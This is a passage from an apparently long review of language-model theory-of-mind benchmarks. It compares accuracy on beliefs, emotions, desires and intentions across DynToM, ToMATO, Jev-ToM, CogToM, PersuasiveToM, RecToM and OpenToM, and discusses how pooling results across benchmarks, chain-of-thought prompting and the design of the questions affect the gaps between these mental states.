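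This produced 806 questions, including 237 on false beliefs about beliefs, 127 on emotions and 122 on intentions. Hiding the characters' thoughts, goals and personalities from each other helped create misunderstandings. Human judges found misunderstandings in 51% of a sample of exchanges, compared with 30.5% when the characters could see this information.

| Accuracy in per cent | Belief | Emotion | Intention |
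|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, all second-order questions | 55.9 | 62.2 | 58.4 |
| Nine models, false beliefs only | 49.6 | 56.4 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, all second-order questions | 65.2 | 71.9 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, false beliefs only | 60.2 | 72.0 | 47.4 |
| People, all second-order questions | 87.5 | 81.2 | 93.8 |
| People, false beliefs only | 84.4 | 71.9 | 78.1 |

The advantage for emotions returns on second-order questions. All nine models score higher on what B thinks A feels than on what B thinks A believes, by an average of 6.3 points. Every model also shows this advantage in Gong and colleagues' results, which include five reasoning models, and the average lead there is about 11 points.

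A later paper by the same NTT team separates second-order questions where the second speaker is right from those where the speaker is wrong. In *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (2026), Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues report these scores for two of the stronger models:

| | Second speaker is right about: belief | Emotion | Intention | Second speaker is wrong about: belief | Emotion | Intention |
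|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 69.1 | 71.7 | 70.7 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.7 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 60.6 | 70.1 | 57.1 |

When the second speaker is right, both models are nearly as accurate on one kind of mental state as on another, much as they are on first-order questions. When the speaker is wrong, accuracy drops by about 20 points on intentions and 9 to 13 points on beliefs in both models, while accuracy on emotions drops by 6 points in one model and not at all in the other. So in these two models, the lead for emotions comes mainly from questions involving false beliefs. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, do 4 to 7 points better on emotions even when the second speaker is right.

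Differences in how openly the text shows each state don't easily explain this pattern, because the program deletes accurate and mistaken thoughts alike. Later lines in the conversation may explain the trouble with intentions. If Ethan wrongly expects Liam to refuse to help, Liam's next lines show that he does help, and a model that has read them may reject Ethan's expectation. Mistakes about feelings may be milder, because a thought such as "concerned and annoyed" can be half right, and the conversation still supports much of it. Nobody has tested either idea.

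Unlike the models, people showed no sign of doing better on the emotion questions. They got 23 of 32 questions right on false beliefs about emotions and 27 of 32 on false beliefs about beliefs, though with so few questions the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini matched people on the emotion questions but scored 24 points lower on beliefs and 31 lower on intentions.

### Writing out the reasoning

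Chain-of-thought prompting did not raise the average belief score on DynToM. In *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, it helped two weaker models more with beliefs than with emotions, as one would expect if beliefs take more steps to infer. On first-order questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 13.5 points on beliefs and 9.7 on emotions. Llama-3-8B gained 9.9 and 3.8 points when its answer was made to begin with "Let's think step-by-step". But both models gained about as much on intentions as on beliefs, or more, and gained most on knowledge. Emotions may be easier to recognise without step-by-step reasoning.

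The benefit does not extend to stronger models. Llama-3-70B lost almost 2 points on both beliefs and emotions with the same opening words. GPT-4o mini's first-order average fell from 77.7% to 50.5% when the prompt asked it to think step by step, so the effect depends heavily on the model and the wording. Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models scored lower on ToMATO than comparable models without reasoning training. They also found that letting OpenAI's reasoning models think for longer made almost no difference.

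### Why the gap may have closed

If the first-order gap arose because DynToM's stories show feelings openly, it should disappear in ToMATO, where no narrator mentions that anyone "feels insecure". It does disappear, but ToMATO differs from DynToM in other ways that could also have closed the gap.

The distractors are one such difference. In ToMATO, every option for a belief question is a thought that began with "I think", so a model cannot lose points by confusing beliefs with other mental states, a mistake that was possible in *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind*.

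ToMATO's questions are also less ambiguous. Each one quotes the line the character is speaking, while DynToM asks about a character's belief in a whole scene. The models playing the characters were told to think something different each time, and reviewers screened for questions with more than one right answer. Beliefs that last through a conversation should therefore cause fewer problems. The screening could also have closed the gap by removing the hardest belief questions, but this seems unlikely because more first-order questions remained about beliefs (551) than about emotions (495).

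The inferences are probably shorter as well. A character has a thought and immediately says something based on it, so the test-taker usually only needs to infer the thought from the line. Both characters in ToMATO hear everything that is said, so few of the first-order questions are about beliefs like Nadia's, which depended on a missed announcement. Its first-order results therefore provide little evidence about beliefs that take several steps to infer.

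Deleting the thoughts does not hide them completely. Because each question quotes the spoken line, the word-matching rule gives a rough idea of how much of a thought reappears in what the character says. It scores 40.8% on first-order beliefs and 35.6% on emotions, so the spoken lines repeat slightly more of the wording of beliefs. This could have helped models with beliefs and narrowed the gap. On second-order questions, the rule does almost 10 points better on beliefs than on emotions, yet the models do better on emotions, so they are not relying on shared words alone. The rule also misses tone, such as Liam's unstated impatience when he says "Come on, Ethan".

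Openness may also explain why eight of the nine models scored higher on extraverted characters than on introverted ones, by up to 3.2 points. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that this is because extraverts express their emotions more. But all nine models also scored higher on agreeable characters than on disagreeable ones, by up to 5 points, and agreeable people are not obviously more open about their thoughts and feelings. These scores combine all five kinds of mental state, so they cannot show whether extraversion makes emotions in particular easier to recognise.

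## Pooled results and persuasion dialogues in 2025 and 2026

Tests from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting results on whether beliefs are the hardest mental state for language models. In a collection of psychological tasks and a set of questions about novels, models do worse on beliefs than on both emotions and intentions, as they did in DynToM. In two sets of dialogues, scores for beliefs fall between those for desires and intentions. Pooling questions from many benchmarks also produces a wide gap, but most of it is due to which benchmarks supplied the questions.

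### Jev-ToM's pooled scores

*Jev-ToM*, published by researchers in Hong Kong in October 2026, pools 11,117 English questions from nine benchmarks and sorts most of them by the mental state they concern. It focuses mainly on typed decision models, which choose between given options and return probabilities instead of text, but it also covers seven ordinary language models. One of the newest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 63.5% on beliefs, 76.2% on goals, desires and intentions, and 79.5% on emotions.

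The researchers told the models to return only the label of an answer. Luna ran at low reasoning effort, so it may have reasoned briefly before answering, but the other six models had no real opportunity to do so. If beliefs take more steps to infer than emotions, this set-up puts the models at a greater disadvantage on belief questions. Luna is also cheap, with a price close to GPT-4o mini's, so its scores are not the best that a 2026 model could achieve.

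The combined score of 76.2% does not show how Luna does on intentions alone. On ToMATO, models found desires easier than intentions.

### How pooling can create a gap

Suppose an easy benchmark has questions about beliefs and emotions, and a hard one has questions only about beliefs. Suppose also that a model answers 80% of the questions in the easy benchmark correctly and 50% in the hard one, whatever mental state the questions are about.

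| Accuracy in per cent | Beliefs | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | 80 | 80 |
| Hard benchmark | 50 | no questions |
| Average | 65 | 80 |

The averages differ by 15 points, although the kind of mental state makes no difference to this model.

Luna's belief score has the same problem, because it averages eight benchmarks while the emotion score covers only three of them: ToMATO, ToMBench and CogToM. ToMBench and CogToM are collections of multiple-choice questions based mostly on tasks from psychology. The other five include ToMi and BigToM, which use short stories about changes that a character may miss, and Hi-ToM, which asks what characters think other characters believe. OpenToM has longer stories, and FANToM has conversations in which some participants miss part of what the others say. The table gives Luna's accuracy in per cent, with the number of questions in brackets.

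| Benchmark | Beliefs | Goals, desires and intentions | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | 81.7 (218) | 73.1 (145) | 68.0 (103) |
| ToMATO | 80.3 (289) | 84.2 (546) | 79.7 (256) |
| CogToM | 70.7 (440) | 94.5 (469) | 90.9 (331) |
| ToMi | 67.7 (96) | – | – |
| BigToM | 65.0 (400) | – | – |
| Hi-ToM | 60.5 (124) | – | – |
| OpenToM | 57.9 (2,384) | 53.0 (149) | – |
| FANToM | 24.2 (227) | – | – |
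| Average of all benchmarks with such questions | 63.5 | 76.2 | 79.5 |
| Average of ToMBench, ToMATO and CogToM | 77.6 | 83.9 | 79.5 |

On the three benchmarks that cover all three groups, Luna's emotion score is 2 points above its belief score, instead of 16. Its lead on goals, desires and intentions over beliefs falls from 12.7 points to 6.4. On the five benchmarks without emotion questions, Luna averages 55.1% on beliefs, but those benchmarks can't show whether it would have done better on emotions in the same stories.

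FANToM alone lowers the belief average by more than 5 points. Its questions have two options, so random guessing would get about half of them right, but Luna gets fewer than a quarter. It must be choosing the wrong answer systematically, much as three-year-olds do in the Sally-Anne task. This failure on beliefs is serious but specific to questions about who heard what.

The researchers gave every benchmark equal weight so that a large one could not dominate the average. This doesn't solve the problem that the two averages come from different benchmarks. Weighting by the number of questions would make the problem worse, because OpenToM supplies 57% of the belief questions, and the gap would grow to about 22 points.

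### The gap inside single benchmarks

The other language models show the same effect to different degrees. This table gives the emotion score minus the belief score, in percentage points.

| | Pooled | Average of the three shared benchmarks | ToMBench | ToMATO | CogToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 16.0 | 2.0 | −13.7 | −0.6 | 20.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 12.8 | 1.1 | −14.0 | 0.9 | 16.4 |
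| GPT-4o mini | 20.5 | 4.8 | −2.6 | −3.8 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.2 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 21.2 | 10.9 | −0.3 | 2.6 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 5.6 | −6.6 | 1.1 | 22.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 21.4 | 18.5 | 2.4 | 16.9 | 36.3 |
| Average | 18.8 | 7.2 | −4.8 | 2.7 | 23.8 |

Using only the shared benchmarks cuts the average gap from 18.8 to 7.2 points. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from CogToM. On ToMATO, six of the seven models have a gap of less than 4 points in either direction. The seventh, SmolLM3-3B, scores barely above chance on ToMATO's belief questions. On ToMBench, most models do better on beliefs than on emotions, but the benchmark has only 103 emotion questions, so the small differences mean little.

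On OpenToM, all seven models score 3 to 13 points higher on beliefs than on goals, desires and intentions.

The sorting is not perfect. An AI agent helped check which mental state each ToMBench question concerns, and no independent person repeated the check. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, scored slightly higher overall than Luna. This is surprising and suggests that the overall scores are a poor guide to ability. Neither problem could easily produce a gap of more than 16 points for every model on one benchmark and close to zero for most models on another.

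### Why CogToM fits the ordering

In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) turned 46 tasks, mostly from psychology, into 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. They tested 22 models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Most scores on emotions and desires fell between 80% and 95%, while scores on beliefs varied widely from model to model. *CogToM* plots these results without giving exact averages, but Jev-ToM's figures for a subset of the questions are consistent with the plot.

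The gap between emotion and belief tasks is much larger for models than for people. Before Tong and colleagues settled the answer key, pairs of trained annotators independently answered questions from most of the tasks. Each pair chose the same answer about 94% of the time on the emotion tasks and 90% on the belief tasks, averaged over tasks. Ambiguous belief questions may therefore explain a few points of the models' gap, but probably not 20.

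CogToM's emotion questions are easy only partly because the stories name the feelings. In some tasks the story gives the character's reaction and the question is what caused it, but in others the reader has to infer the feeling. In one sample story, a manager announces that Xiao Ming has been promoted, and Xiao Li has long been looking forward to this promotion. One question is how Xiao Ming will feel, and the options are happy, angry, jealous and expectant. The story does not describe Xiao Ming's reaction, but promotions usually make people happy, so one step of inference is enough to answer.

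GPT-5.1 scored 96% on one of the emotion tasks, which is about characters who hide what they feel, but only 62% on a task about whether someone who has not seen something can know about it. Unless the stories reveal the hidden feelings elsewhere, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that emotions are easy because characters show them. It fits better with the idea that emotions take fewer steps to infer.

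CogToM's belief tasks also differ from its emotion tasks in that at least four of the six are about false beliefs, such as a mistaken belief about where an object is or what a container holds. Models averaged about 15 points lower on second-order false beliefs, and on a task in which something unexpected breaks a predictable sequence, than on first-order tasks. Models may therefore score lower on beliefs than on emotions because the beliefs are false, rather than because of how openly the story presents them. On ToMATO's second-order questions, the lead for emotions also came mainly from cases in which a character was wrong.

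Scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In the desire category, models averaged about 95% on a task about having several desires at once but only about 60% on one about people's different tastes. That difference is larger than most models' gap between emotions and beliefs, so a benchmark with other tasks could easily produce a different ordering of the categories.

### Novels and counselling sessions

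A fairer comparison would use the same texts and question format for every mental state. *EvolvTrip* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes close with LitCharToM, a set of 2,539 questions about characters in 20 classic books. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the plot, the dialogue and annotations of what the characters think and do. Each question has four options, and the wrong ones are plausible misreadings of the character.

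Yang and colleagues also tested whether a written list of mental states helps. GPT-4o drew up short entries recording what each character believes, wants, feels and intends, and the researchers added the relevant ones to the prompt. These are the averages for sixteen models, in per cent:

| | Belief | Desire | Intention | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot only | 59.2 | 61.2 | 63.5 | 63.2 |
| Plot and list of mental states | 61.8 | 63.1 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

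LitCharToM fits the ordering better than any other test here. When given only the plot, all sixteen models score lower on beliefs than on emotions and intentions. Their scores on those two are nearly equal. This pattern is what one would expect if novels show emotions and intentions more openly than beliefs. But the gap is only about 4 points, a third of DynToM's. It is about the same for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which scored 68.4% on beliefs, 72.0% on intentions and 72.8% on emotions.

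The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same questions. If GPT-4o wrote slightly harder questions about beliefs, all sixteen scores on those questions would be lower.

Much like the DynToM researchers, Yang and colleagues think that characters' actions in their material reveal intentions and emotions, and that characters' private thoughts reveal emotions most strongly and beliefs least. They did not measure this, but their list of mental states provides an indirect test. If they are right, writing the beliefs down should help most with questions that depend on unstated beliefs. Instead, the list raised belief scores by 2.7 points and emotion scores by 3.6, so the gap widened slightly. The gains were small for every mental state, though, which suggests that the entries often did not contain the answer. A list that contained the answers would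 be a stronger test.

Results from conversations between real people look similar. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models about beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust in the same excerpts from counselling, emotional support and charity appeals. Most of the models answered at least 80% of these questions correctly. Yadav and colleagues single out trust (how much rapport one speaker has with the other) as difficult, but do not report a special weakness on beliefs.

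### Persuasion: beliefs in the middle

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PersuasiveToM*, used 525 dialogues in which one character tries to talk another into something. In one of them, Bob wants Alice to join a tour of a botanical garden. Alice answers, "I really wanted to go shopping this weekend." After each turn there are questions about both characters:

- A desire question is about the goal of the persuasion, such as whether Alice is likely to join the tour.
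- A belief question is about what one character takes the other's attitude to be. Bob believes that Alice is hesitant, and Alice believes that Bob is enthusiastic.
- An intention question is about the purpose of a particular remark.

Eight models answered without explaining their choices. The human scores are the majority answers of three graduate students on 50 dialogues.

| | Options | Average of the models (%) | GPT-4o (%) | People (%) |
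|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader's desire | 2 | 87.6 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Persuader's belief | 4 | 75.2 | 89.5 | 92.3 |
| Persuader's intention | 6 | 43.5 | 46.0 | 78.0 |
| Persuadee's desire | 3 | 65.5 | 50.1 | 84.6 |
| Persuadee's belief | 4 | 72.5 | 80.0 | 87.9 |
| Persuadee's intention | 4 | 86.1 | 88.8 | 94.5 |

PersuasiveToM's results don't follow the same order as DynToM's. Beliefs rank second for both characters, while desires and intentions swap places. The different numbers of answer options don't explain this, because the order stays the same for both characters after a standard correction for guessing, (score − chance) / (100 − chance).

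How well models do on the intention questions depends heavily on how the answers are written. When the question is about the persuadee, the answer often repeats what they have just said. For example, after Alice mentions shopping, the correct answer is that she wants to go shopping. When the question is about the persuader, the model has to match a remark to one of six principles from the psychology of persuasion, such as making something seem scarce or offering a benefit.

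These categories are hard to separate. In another dialogue, Bob praises Bali for its rafting, volcanoes and hidden waterfalls. According to the answer key, he intends to make the experience seem unique or scarce. GPT-4o chose the option about concessions, promises or benefits, which is a reasonable reading of a speech about how much fun the trip would be. Models score twice as high on the persuadee's intentions as on the persuader's.

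This supports one part of the DynToM hypothesis, that mental states are easier to identify when the text states them. It is not evidence that beliefs are the mental states usually left unstated.

Desires are harder to track when they change during the dialogue. The persuader wants the same thing throughout, so a model that has understood the goal can give the same answer every time. The persuadee starts out reluctant, hesitates and is eventually persuaded. Yu and colleagues found that models made most of their mistakes about the persuadee's desire in the middle of the dialogue. GPT-4o did especially badly, but chain-of-thought prompting raised its score from 50.1% to 68.7%.

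The belief questions may also be unusually similar to emotion questions. "Hesitant", "curious" and "enthusiastic" describe attitudes that people show in their tone and choice of words. Some of the wrong options have a different overall tone, so a model can rule them out by recognising whether a remark sounds positive or negative.

### Film recommendations and the value of written reasoning

*RecToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) tested five models on 336 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. It tested each model once with direct answers and once with chain-of-thought prompting.

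| | Answer format | Direct answer (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker's desire | Yes or no | 89.5 | 83.2 | 98.3 |
| Recommender's belief | One of 7 options | 64.5 | 73.0 | 96.8 |
| Seeker's intention, broad categories | All that apply out of 4 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 82.7 |
| Recommender's intention, broad categories | All that apply out of 5 | 39.4 | 42.9 | 86.3 |
| Seeker's intention, narrow categories | All that apply out of 16 | 29.0 | 27.4 | 59.9 |
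| Recommender's intention, narrow categories | All that apply out of 10 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 64.3 |

Belief scores are again lower than desire scores and higher than intention scores. Intention scores are low because a model has to select every correct category and no others, which people also found difficult.

The comparison with desires is more informative. People did almost equally well on both, but the models scored 25 points lower on beliefs when they answered directly. Some of this gap comes from guessing, since chance is 50% on the desire questions and 14% on the belief questions. A habit of saying yes may also have helped the models with desires, since they said yes about 93% of the time on other yes-or-no questions, which asked whether a remark would be effective.

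The belief questions in RecToM take several steps to answer. For example, a model might have to work out what the recommender believes about the seeker's attitude to the film *Elf*. The answer combines who suggested the film, whether the seeker has seen it, and whether the seeker liked it or accepted the suggestion. The seeker may have said all of this openly, as in "I haven't seen Elf", so the difficulty is in combining these facts, not in finding hidden evidence.

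Chain-of-thought prompting raised every model's belief score and lowered every model's desire score, by averages of 8.5 and 6.3 points. This shrank the gap between the two from 25 points to 10. Li and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps little overall, which is true of most of their questions but not of those about beliefs. The DynToM hypothesis predicts this pattern for questions that take several steps, although DynToM's own results did not show it.

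### Free-text beliefs

*Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026), by Ma, Guo and colleagues, reports the largest gap. They removed 21 of the PersuasiveToM dialogues and relabelled the rest to make the ToM-BPD dataset. Models had to identify the persuadee's desire and beliefs at each of 399 turns. The experiment did not score intentions or emotions.

| Accuracy in per cent | Desire | Belief |
|---|---|---|
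| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.8 | 21.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 50.4 | 38.6 |
| Mixtral-7B | 45.6 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.4 | 25.7 |

The desire and belief columns measure different things, so the 50-point gap between them is not strong evidence that beliefs are harder. For desire, the model chooses between unwilling, uncertain and willing. For belief, it writes a description, which GPT-5 grades. A description earns a full point if it matches the labelled beliefs in both tone and reasons, half a point if only the tone is right, and otherwise nothing.

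The labels make the low belief scores hard to interpret. Annotators took the beliefs from the persuadee's positive and negative remarks, including earlier unanswered objections. They then used the same remarks to label the persuadee's desire as willing if all were positive, unwilling if all were negative, and uncertain if they were mixed.

A model that correctly identifies the desire should therefore also know whether the beliefs are positive, negative or mixed. GPT-5 identified the desire correctly on about 72% of turns. Half a point for each of those turns would give it a belief score of about 36% even if it never identified a reason, but it scored 21.8%. Some of the lost points must come from how it phrased its descriptions or how the grader judged them.

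Qwen-3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 17 points higher than GPT-5 on beliefs, though it did far worse on desires. Its belief score rose from 38.6% to 54.6% when Ma and colleagues used their full method, which includes giving the model labelled examples from similar dialogues. The model may have learned something about persuasion from the examples, but it could also see from them what kind of description the grader would accept.

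## OpenToM and appraisal tests: emotions that must be inferred

If language models struggle with beliefs because stories leave them unstated, they should struggle just as much with unstated emotions. OpenToM, a 2024 benchmark, comes close to testing this because its developers tried to remove every sign of how one character reacts to another's actions. Models that answered directly were poor at inferring both beliefs and emotions. When they wrote out their reasoning, the best of them got most beliefs right but hardly improved on emotions. Unstated emotions can therefore be at least as hard as unstated beliefs, but apparently for a different reason.

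### How OpenToM keeps feelings out of the text

*OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Sally-Anne task to give the characters reasons for what they do. Each story has a mover, who moves an object, and an observer, who may or may not see it happen. Each likes or dislikes the object. The mover is considerate, inconsiderate or "negativistic" (wanting to make the observer uncomfortable), and is sometimes wrong about what the observer likes. GPT-3.5-Turbo turned these features into 596 stories of about 200 words, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote another 100 longer ones. Each story has 23 questions.

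The researchers instructed the model that wrote the stories not to describe the observer's attitude to the move. They also searched the drafts for giveaway words such as "smile", "gratitude", "upset" and "out of reach", and rewrote 17.8% of the drafts. They made sure that each story mentions whether the observer saw the move. OpenToM's stories therefore state the main evidence for a belief but leave out the feeling, which is nearly the reverse of John's story in DynToM, where the text named most of his feelings.

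### The scarf story

Diego and Amir live in the same apartment complex. Diego hates scarves, while Amir loves them and always wears one. They walk onto the patio and see a colourful scarf in a basket. Diego drops it into a donation bin. Amir watches him, but Diego doesn't notice.

| Question about Amir | Natural answer | What the reader has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Does he think the scarf is still where it was? | No | He saw Diego move it |
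| Where exactly does he think it is? | In the donation bin | He saw where Diego put it |
| How does he think the fullness of the basket has changed? | Less full | He saw the move, the scarf came out of the basket, and removing something leaves a basket emptier |
| How does he think access to the scarf has changed? | Less accessible | He saw the move, the scarf is in a donation bin, and people don't usually help themselves from one |
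| What is his attitude to what Diego did? | Negative | He loves scarves, and he saw Diego get rid of one |

Xu and colleagues call the questions about fullness and access "multi-hop" and count three steps in each. The attitude question takes two steps. The reader has to identify what Amir knows and then use social common sense to judge how he would react. The possible answers are positive, neutral and negative. The story's only description of his reaction is that he "watched curiously", which if anything suggests a neutral attitude.

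Attitude questions also don't require a model to work out whether a character saw an event, as many belief questions do. In another story, Andrew takes a hat in a glass bottle from the backyard to his room after Richard has left. To say where Richard thinks the hat is, a model has to realise that he missed the move. The attitude question is about how Richard would feel assuming he *had* seen it.

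### Location, multi-step and attitude scores

Xu and colleagues scored the models by macro F1. For each answer option, F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it picks that option) with recall (how many of the questions with that answer it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each answer option, so a model cannot score well by always giving the most common answer. The table gives these scores out of 100 for first-order questions. "Location" means whether the object is still in its original place. Scores for exact location are harder to interpret because "in the bottle" and "in Andrew's room" both correctly describe where the hat is.

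| | Location | Multi-step | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49.1 | 34.5 | 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, direct answer | 43.9 | 46.8 | 41.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, direct answer | 51.2 | 55.6 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, direct answer | 64.3 | 65.8 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, chain-of-thought | 58.7 | 54.7 | 44.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, chain-of-thought | 78.4 | 61.0 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, chain-of-thought | 94.2 | 83.5 | 58.0 |
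| Agreement between three people | 99.0 | 85.5 | 86.2 |

In the direct answers, all three models scored lowest on attitude questions. Guessing also scores much lower on these than on location questions, which have only two options. GPT-4-Turbo got 30% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on location and 32% of the way on attitude, so by that measure the two were about equally hard for it. On location, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than guessing and Mixtral did barely better.

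Even this comparison overstates how well the models understand beliefs, because half of the location questions are about the mover, who knows that the object has moved. GPT-4-Turbo scored 46 points higher on these questions than on those about the observer. All the attitude questions are about the observer, so when it answered directly, GPT-4-Turbo was probably worse at saying what an observer believed than how the same observer felt.

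With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4-Turbo gained 30 points on location questions and 18 on multi-step questions, but less than 4 on attitude questions. It was then 89% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on location and 38% of the way on attitude. It scored 82.8 on second-order location questions, such as whether Diego thinks that Amir thinks the scarf is still in the basket. Each score is an average over five samples of 50 stories. Without chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4-Turbo's location and attitude scores varied by about 6 points between samples, so its gain on attitude could be chance, but its gain on location is too large to be.

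GPT-4-Turbo did much better on the multi-step questions than on the attitude questions, which take fewer steps, so the number of steps does not explain why attitudes stayed hard. Disagreement about the right answers does not explain it either, because the three annotators agreed about as often on attitudes as on multi-step questions. GPT-4-Turbo came within 2 points of their agreement on the multi-step questions but fell 28 points short on attitudes.

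### Judging the act by the person who did it

In most of its mistakes about attitudes, GPT-4-Turbo labelled a positive or neutral attitude as negative. When it answered directly, it recognised 95% of the negative attitudes but only 26% of the positive and 19% of the neutral ones.

Xu and colleagues think the models took a shortcut by judging the observer's attitude from the mover's personality. They designed some stories to detect this. In one, Sam loves rubber ducks, but Amy thinks he hates them. Amy is considerate, so she puts a rubber duck in her own backpack to spare him the sight of it. Sam sees only that she has taken it, and he is likely to be annoyed. A model that answers "positive" because Amy means well has used information Sam doesn't have.

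The mistakes fit this account. When GPT-4-Turbo answered directly, the mover was always inconsiderate or negativistic in cases where it mistook a positive attitude for a negative one, and always considerate in cases where it mistook a neutral attitude for a positive one. Two of the three personalities are unpleasant, so if personality made no difference, about two thirds of the movers in the first kind of mistake would be unpleasant and about one third in the second would be considerate. The evidence is weaker for neutral attitudes mistaken for negative ones, where 80% of the movers were unpleasant, not far above two thirds.

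If this is right, the model has difficulty with emotions partly because it fails to separate what the narrator has told the reader from what Sam can know. It should then help to have the model first list the events that the character knows about. Xu and colleagues tried this with a method called SimToM. GPT-4-Turbo's score rose from 64.3 to 83.8 on location but fell from 54.4 to 48.8 on attitude. This isn't conclusive, because the prompt also repeated the full story before the question, including the mover's personality and motives. A prompt that had the model ask and answer its own follow-up questions worked best for attitude, but the score was still only 61.7.

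Using the mover's personality may also not always be a mistake. Amir has known Diego for some time and may well know what he is like. People judge an act partly by what they know of the person, and they may give a considerate friend who takes something away the benefit of the doubt. But the annotators read the same stories and mostly agreed with one another, so the models' answers differ from people's whether or not that counts as an error.

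Training did not solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. They increased the number of attitude examples tenfold to give the model more practice, but it scored only 54.7 on attitude, compared with 97.8 on location and 93.6 on multi-step questions.

### Later results on OpenToM

The method described in *PICTURE*, which has a model spell out what a character does and doesn't know, gives a clearer picture of what makes each kind of question hard. These are the scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo, again as macro F1 out of 100:

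| Prompt | Location | Multi-step | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 43.9 | 46.8 | 41.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 59.1 | 52.5 | 46.8 |
| Make a plan, then follow it | 63.3 | 64.3 | 49.3 |
| Spell out what the character does and doesn't know | 85.4 | 68.0 | 52.1 |

Spelling out the character's knowledge added 22 points on location compared with the planning prompt, but only 3 on attitude. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to attitude questions often assuming that the character saw everything, so there is little the character doesn't know. The same model gained only 2 to 3 points on intentions and desires in ToMBench, perhaps because false beliefs are less common in those questions. On OpenToM, then, models seem to struggle with beliefs mainly because they have trouble working out who knows what, and with unstated feelings for some other reason.

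Training has since brought models close to perfect on OpenToM's belief questions. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's score from 49 to 99 on first-order location questions and from 55 to 91 on multi-step ones. These questions are still difficult even for a recent model such as GPT-5.6-Luna without such training or written reasoning.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* has the newest comparison of attitude questions with multi-step questions, and it tests three small open models. The models did not write out any reasoning, and each model's answer was the option to which it assigned the highest probability.

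| Accuracy in per cent | Attitude | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.5 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.1 | 40.9 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 35.1 | 35.9 |

Two of the three models did better on attitudes, but the number of options could explain that. In the published examples, the attitude question has three options and the multi-step question has six. Three of the six are about access to the scarf, although the question is about how full the basket is. A model would get 17% of the multi-step questions right by guessing, or 33% if it first ruled out those three options. So it is unclear which kind of question is harder for these models, but GPT-oss-20B was barely better than guessing on attitudes.

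### How beliefs shape emotions

OpenToM classifies attitudes only as good, bad or indifferent. But naming a particular emotion often requires knowing what the person believes. According to cognitive appraisal theory, a leading psychological account of emotion, this is because an emotion depends on how the person judges an event, for example whether it helps or hinders their goals, whether they expected it, whether it is fair, who is responsible and how much control they have.

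Suppose Ana and Ben are contestants on a game show, and each chooses in secret to split a prize or steal it. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that person takes everything. They promise each other to split, but Ben steals while Ana keeps her promise. The loss is bad for Ana however she sees it, but she is likely to be angry if she blames Ben for breaking his word, and more likely to feel regret if she blames herself for trusting him. The events are the same in both cases, so the reader has to work out what Ana believes about them to infer which emotion she feels.

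This is why answering an emotion question can require inferring a belief, as in the child test about the swapped drink. Inferring such an emotion takes at least as many steps as inferring the belief it depends on.

Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, tested whether models can follow these links. They wrote short scenarios about the game show, a business deal and a commitment in a relationship. In each one, two people choose whether to cooperate or betray. The scenarios varied in what the two people chose, whether the outcome seemed fair and who was responsible. GPT-4 rephrased each scenario in three ways, which helped bring the total to 432. The scenarios describe what happened and how the character judges it, using as few emotion words as possible. The model had to choose the character's main emotion from anger, disappointment, joy, pride, regret and relief.

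| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 57.9 |
| o3-mini | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 |
| Random guessing | 16.7 |

These scores are well above chance, but they are low for a task whose scenario already gives the character's judgement. The text includes the belief and leaves out the emotion, the reverse of what DynToM presumably does. The reasoning model, o3-mini, did no better than the much simpler Gemma. Written reasoning also did little to improve attitude scores on OpenToM.

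However, the answer key comes from appraisal theory and earlier psychological findings, not from people who read these scenarios, so some answers marked wrong may be sensible. Someone whose partner has cheated them can be both angry and disappointed, but the test accepts only one answer. A model may understand the situation and still choose the other emotion. Yeo and Jaidka also asked no belief questions that would allow a direct comparison, and three of their four models were small.

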